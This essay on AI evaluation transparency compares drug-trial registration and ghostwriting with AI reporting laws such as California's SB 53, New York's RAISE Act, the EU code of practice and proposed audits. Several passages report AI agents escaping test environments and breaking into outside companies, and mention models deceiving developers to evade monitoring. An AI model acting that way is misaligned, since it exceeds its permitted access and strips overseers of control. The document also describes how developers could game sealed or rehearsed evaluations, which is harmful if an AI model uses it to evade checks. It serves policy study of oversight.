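A developer could keep the sensitive part of the entry in a private file. It would run the file through a standard formula that produces a short code, called a hash, and publish the code with the date. Nobody can work back from the code to the file, but changing even a comma in the file produces a different code. When the developer later shares the file, with the public or only with an outside reviewer, anyone who has it can check that it matches the published code. The public part of the entry could still give the threat, the number of tests and the deadline for reporting.

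If plans are sealed, a developer could cheat by sealing five different ones, running all five, and opening only the one that suits the result. To prevent this, the registry would have to number every sealed entry and require the developer to account for each one by the deadline. A reviewer would also need to read the plan, because a hash can show that the file hasn't changed but not that the plan was specific.

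A date, sealed or not, also can't show that the developer hadn't already run the test. To hide an earlier trial, a drug company would need many hospitals to keep quiet about their patients. An AI developer could run the evaluation on Monday, register it on Tuesday with a threshold it expected to pass easily, and run it again on Wednesday. Employees might report this, or an investigator with access to the computer logs might discover it. The arrangement in Maya's entry gives better protection, because an outside organisation keeps the 40 questions until the developer has registered its plan. The developer could still rehearse on similar questions of its own, but it would have to guess how well the rehearsal predicted the result.

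## Who can enforce reporting rules

A developer that secretly rehearses a test, or leaves a bad result out of a system card, risks little unless somebody can discover it and penalize the company. In medicine, three kinds of outsider had such power. Journal editors could refuse a paper, regulators could refuse a drug and demand the data behind it, and courts could order a company to hand over its files. All three used their power less than they could have, and AI developers face only part of it.

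### Editors, regulators and courts

Editors got trials registered by refusing to publish unregistered ones, but they rarely punished anyone for a false byline. *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* (Stern and Lemmens, 2011) examines why. Some editors said that policing authorship was not their job. Journals also had a financial interest, since they sold advertising and reprints, including reprints of ghostwritten articles that companies could use to promote a drug. Universities had not publicly disciplined any of the academics involved. Many of them were powerful, and an inquiry might have spread to department heads who routinely put their names on their staff's papers. Medical licensing boards had imposed no serious sanctions either.

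*Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* (Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry, 2012) cites a study of six leading journals. The share of articles with a ghost author, a guest author or both fell from 29.1% in 1996 to 21.0% in 2008. Ghost authors became rarer, but guest authors were about as common as before. This is what one would expect if editors asked about authorship but did little else. A company loses little by thanking its writer in the acknowledgements, but it still wants a professor listed as the lead author.

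Drug regulators had more power, because a company can't sell a drug without their approval and has to send them its failed trials as well as its successful ones. But they control what a company may sell and claim, not what journals print or doctors prescribe. Doctors prescribed paroxetine to adolescents even though the FDA never approved it for them.

Regulators have also been much better at withholding approval than at punishing companies afterwards. Under the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, a sponsor that fails to post its trial results can face a fine of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day if the results are still missing 30 days after a formal notice. At those rates, which the government has since raised for inflation, a sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe more than $3 million. Yet the FDA appears never to have collected such a fine. It has sent reminders and letters instead,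 although about three in ten trials that very likely had to report results had none on the registry. One likely reason is that to fine a sponsor, the agency has to build a case and perhaps defend it on appeal, while refusing a drug takes no extra effort because the company can't sell it until the agency approves it.

Court cases brought out most of the evidence about ghostwriting, including the files of Wyeth, Merck and Monsanto. The evidence came late, usually after patients had sued over injuries, and only from companies that someone chose to sue. Files on several other drugs, including the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and the painkiller celecoxib, were still under seal when Bosch and colleagues wrote.

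Financial rewards helped bring insiders forward. The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue over false bills on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 25%. In 2004, Pfizer paid $430 million to settle a case about the drug gabapentin, in which the company was accused of paying doctors to put their names on ghostwritten articles. The whistleblower who first reported the marketing received $24.6 million.

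### Suing the guest author

Stern and Lemmens wanted to make guest authors liable for fraud. Many journals require authors to sign a form confirming they meet the authorship criteria. If Lind signs it knowing he doesn't meet them, he makes a false statement to gain something of value, and this harms the journal and its readers. Readers could then sue him together under RICO, an American racketeering law that also allows private lawsuits and triples the damages. RICO requires at least two related offences within ten years, and two papers for the same product could be enough.

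The readers' losses would be small. If a subscription costs $100 and the journal publishes 100 articles a year, one fraudulent article costs each subscriber $1, or $3 after damages are tripled. Together, 10,000 subscribers could claim $30,000. Bosch and colleagues, one of whom worked at a law firm, liked the theory but doubted that any firm would take the case.

Bosch and colleagues proposed adding guest authors to the lawsuits that injured patients already bring against drug companies. If a patient's doctor relied on a guest author's article, directly or through colleagues, and the article hid a side effect, the patient could sue the guest author too. Adding a defendant would cost little, and the damages could be large. Bosch and colleagues knew of no case against a guest author when they wrote, though plaintiffs had begun to sue the companies that supply ghostwriters.

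This kind of liability might persuade academics to look at the data before signing. But it would mostly catch careless ones, since a guest author like Lind can meet the authorship criteria with very little work.

A company that uses a ghostwritten article as evidence also risks having a court ruling in its favour overturned. In 1926, staff at the glass company Hartford-Empire wrote an article praising the company's own moulding method and found a union president to sign it. The company cited the article to get a patent, then sued a rival, Hazel-Atlas, for infringing it. The appeal judges quoted the article when they ruled for Hartford-Empire. In 1944, the US Supreme Court overturned the ruling because the company had deceived the appeal judges. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it secretly drafted an "independent" review and then relied on it in court.

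An ordinary system card has no guest author who could be sued and no editor who could reject it, so any pressure on the developer to report honestly has to come from governments, investors or customers.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the state's rules. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have heavier duties.

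These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public can't see these summaries.

A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years, and this less prominent clause could prove one of the most useful. If a dispute reaches court, a judge could order the company to produce the full text, and outsiders could then compare it with the published version, as researchers did with the drug companies' files.

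New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law because the state rewrote it to match. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 let the state's financial regulator make rules and enforce the law. BillTrack50 lists the fines.

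The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers that sign it send a full report on each such model to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks.

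| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Goes to the AI Office, with a public summary if needed |
| Report on each model | Public summary by the time of release | Much the same as California | Full report to the AI Office, with a public summary if needed |
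| Outside assessment | Developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Much the same as California | Required, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator |
| False statements | Illegal, unless reasonable and in good faith | Much the same as California | Fines for giving the Commission misleading information |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on the gravest risks | No section of its own | Signatories undertake not to retaliate |
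| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission has the powers closest to those of a drug regulator. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. But it doesn't have to approve a model before release, so a developer loses nothing while the Commission decides. The EU also doesn't always require outside checks. GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that the EU's approach to AI products relies on the manufacturer's own declaration that it meets the rules.

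Illinois has gone furthest on outside assessment. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, its law requires large developers to have an independent audit, a provision advocates had failed to get into the California and New York laws. Illinois enacted the law in mid-2026 (KPMG, 2026).

### Gaps in California's law

California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the state can fine. The original maximum was $10 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a series of amendments lowered the maximum, added the good-faith exemption, and narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

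The narrower definition soon made a difference. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply. Under the law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, thinks the gap was a mistake.

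The whistleblower rules are narrow too, protecting only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Maya, who tests models for biological risks, would probably qualify, but a colleague in communications who saw someone delete Maya's warning from the system card probably would not. That colleague would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrowing to late amendments. Covered employees get fairly strong protection. If Maya shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

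SB 53 also lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework that requires "ten attempts per question" is easier to break than one that requires "appropriate testing."

In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The group could not sue OpenAI under the law because only the attorney general can seek a penalty. California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law so far.

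### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. Those laws also offer remedies that SB 53's penalty clause does not. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

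Part of the case concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading, that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said that since the attack it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

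The California Attorney General's Office opened its investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena in late September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's safety reports had not included that figure. The office complains that its subpoenas otherwise yielded mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more. Researchers may eventually learn how OpenAI's staff drafted its public assurances and what they knew at the time, but a settlement could leave those files closed, as it can in drug cases.

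### Congress and the federal bills

Companies can refuse a request much more easily than a subpoena. In August 2026, Congressman Greg Casar led a group asking Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had broken into outside companies during tests. Anthropic answered two weeks later. Casar (2026) wrote back that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. One unanswered question was how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its permitted environment. California got a figure from OpenAI for a similar question.

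Casar set a new deadline of 15 September, but a single member of Congress can't compel a company to reply. A committee can issue a subpoena if its chair or enough of its members want one. Casar's letter still put on record that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic started searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

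The FRONTIER Act, which has bipartisan support, is the main federal proposal for outside checks. It would license independent verification organisations to judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, arguing that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. This claim is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its own systems, but it fits the incidents Anthropic found in its old records.

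Other federal action could weaken existing rules. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of advanced AI because it fears slowing the technology. KPMG warns that a presidential order and the White House's policy framework could lead to challenges to some state laws. A developer therefore can't be sure that the state rules it prepares for will survive.

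### Companies that sell shares

A developer that sells shares to the American public has to meet a stricter standard of honesty, at least towards investors. It must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff can send back questions, and it can't complete the sale until the registration takes effect. The SEC is the closest thing in AI to an editor who can delay a manuscript, although it checks what a company discloses, not whether the company's models are safe.

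The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors must also sign the filing. Investors can sue them personally if it contains a materially false statement or a misleading omission. They can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company generally can't use that defense. Anthropic's system cards don't name anyone answerable for particular claims, but the November filing in which the company said it had met its threshold for automated AI research required signatures.

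Securities law will catch only some misleading safety claims. The claim has to matter to investors, and any damages go to them rather than to people harmed by a model. A rating such as "low" is also an opinion, which is harder to prove false than a test score. Fear of lawsuits can make documents longer instead of clearer, because lawyers list every risk they can think of. But investors can sue without waiting for the attorney general, and a false statement that inflates the share price could cost a company far more than $1 million.

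### Auditors whom the developer pays

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a large group of researchers (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of AI auditors. Private organisations would check developers' safety claims with deep access to confidential material, including staff interviews and records of how a company uses its computing power. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model used only internally can still cause harm. Their conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, for example after a model update.

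The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for all advanced AI. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception. Nobody can yet do audits at the top two levels, so an audit required by law today could still miss something a developer was determined to hide, and the public might trust the certificate more than it deserved.

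Payment is the harder problem. Suppose Nadia's organisation gets half its income from one developer. Half the staff could lose their jobs if she writes a harsh audit, and she knows this when she chooses between "inadequate" and "could be improved". The developer's freedom to hire another auditor next year is enough to put pressure on her, even without a threat. A licence would keep out incompetent auditors, but a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed one.

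Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. They also want the auditors supervised by an official body modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but don't settle on one in their main recommendations. Several of them work for organisations that could win auditing contracts, including METR and Apollo Research.

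One solution is to have companies fund their reviewers without choosing them. Drug companies pay the FDA fees to review their applications, but can't pick the reviewers. New York already plans to charge large AI developers to cover the cost of administering its law, according to BillTrack50. A similar levy could pay for auditors assigned by the state. The state would still need the expertise to choose them well, and developers could lobby for weak appointments, but Nadia's salary would no longer depend on the company's goodwill. Under its terms with Anthropic, METR refuses cash, but Anthropic can still end METR's access.

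### Objections to legal mandates

California applies its full reporting rules only to companies with revenues above $500 million. The most common complaint about reporting laws, that compliance takes money and staff, would be a serious objection if the full rules covered small firms. Outside investigations can also be inexpensive, as METR's small team showed in November. Auditing a whole company would cost more and take up the time of its safety staff, who are in short supply.

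Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a more realistic worry because so few people understand the subject. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's law, discloses that one of its 13 authors now works at Anthropic, another works at the state office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone's judgement was biased, and the state needs staff who know the law well. But the people who advise on the rules, enforce them and work for the companies that must obey them all come from the same small group.

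Companies also worry that reporting could expose their secrets. A government office that collects the unpublished weaknesses of every major model would be an attractive target for spies. California reduces the danger by asking for summaries, limiting which officials can read the reports on internal models, and exempting those reports from public records requests. The exemption also keeps journalists and researchers from checking whether the state acted on the reports. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures on incidents, but without naming the companies.

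I think the strongest objection is that the science is too young for detailed rules. If a legislature had written the best tests of 2024 into law, developers would now be spending time on tests that their models pass or fail for uninteresting reasons. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues see risks in both waiting and acting too early, and regard California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy.

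The science of AI safety testing is immature, which is a good reason not to prescribe tests or passing scores, but a much weaker reason to let developers not disclose which tests they ran. A state can require a complete list of tests, with dates and results, without knowing which ones are useful, just as the FDA required companies to submit their failed trials. SB 53 does not require such a list.
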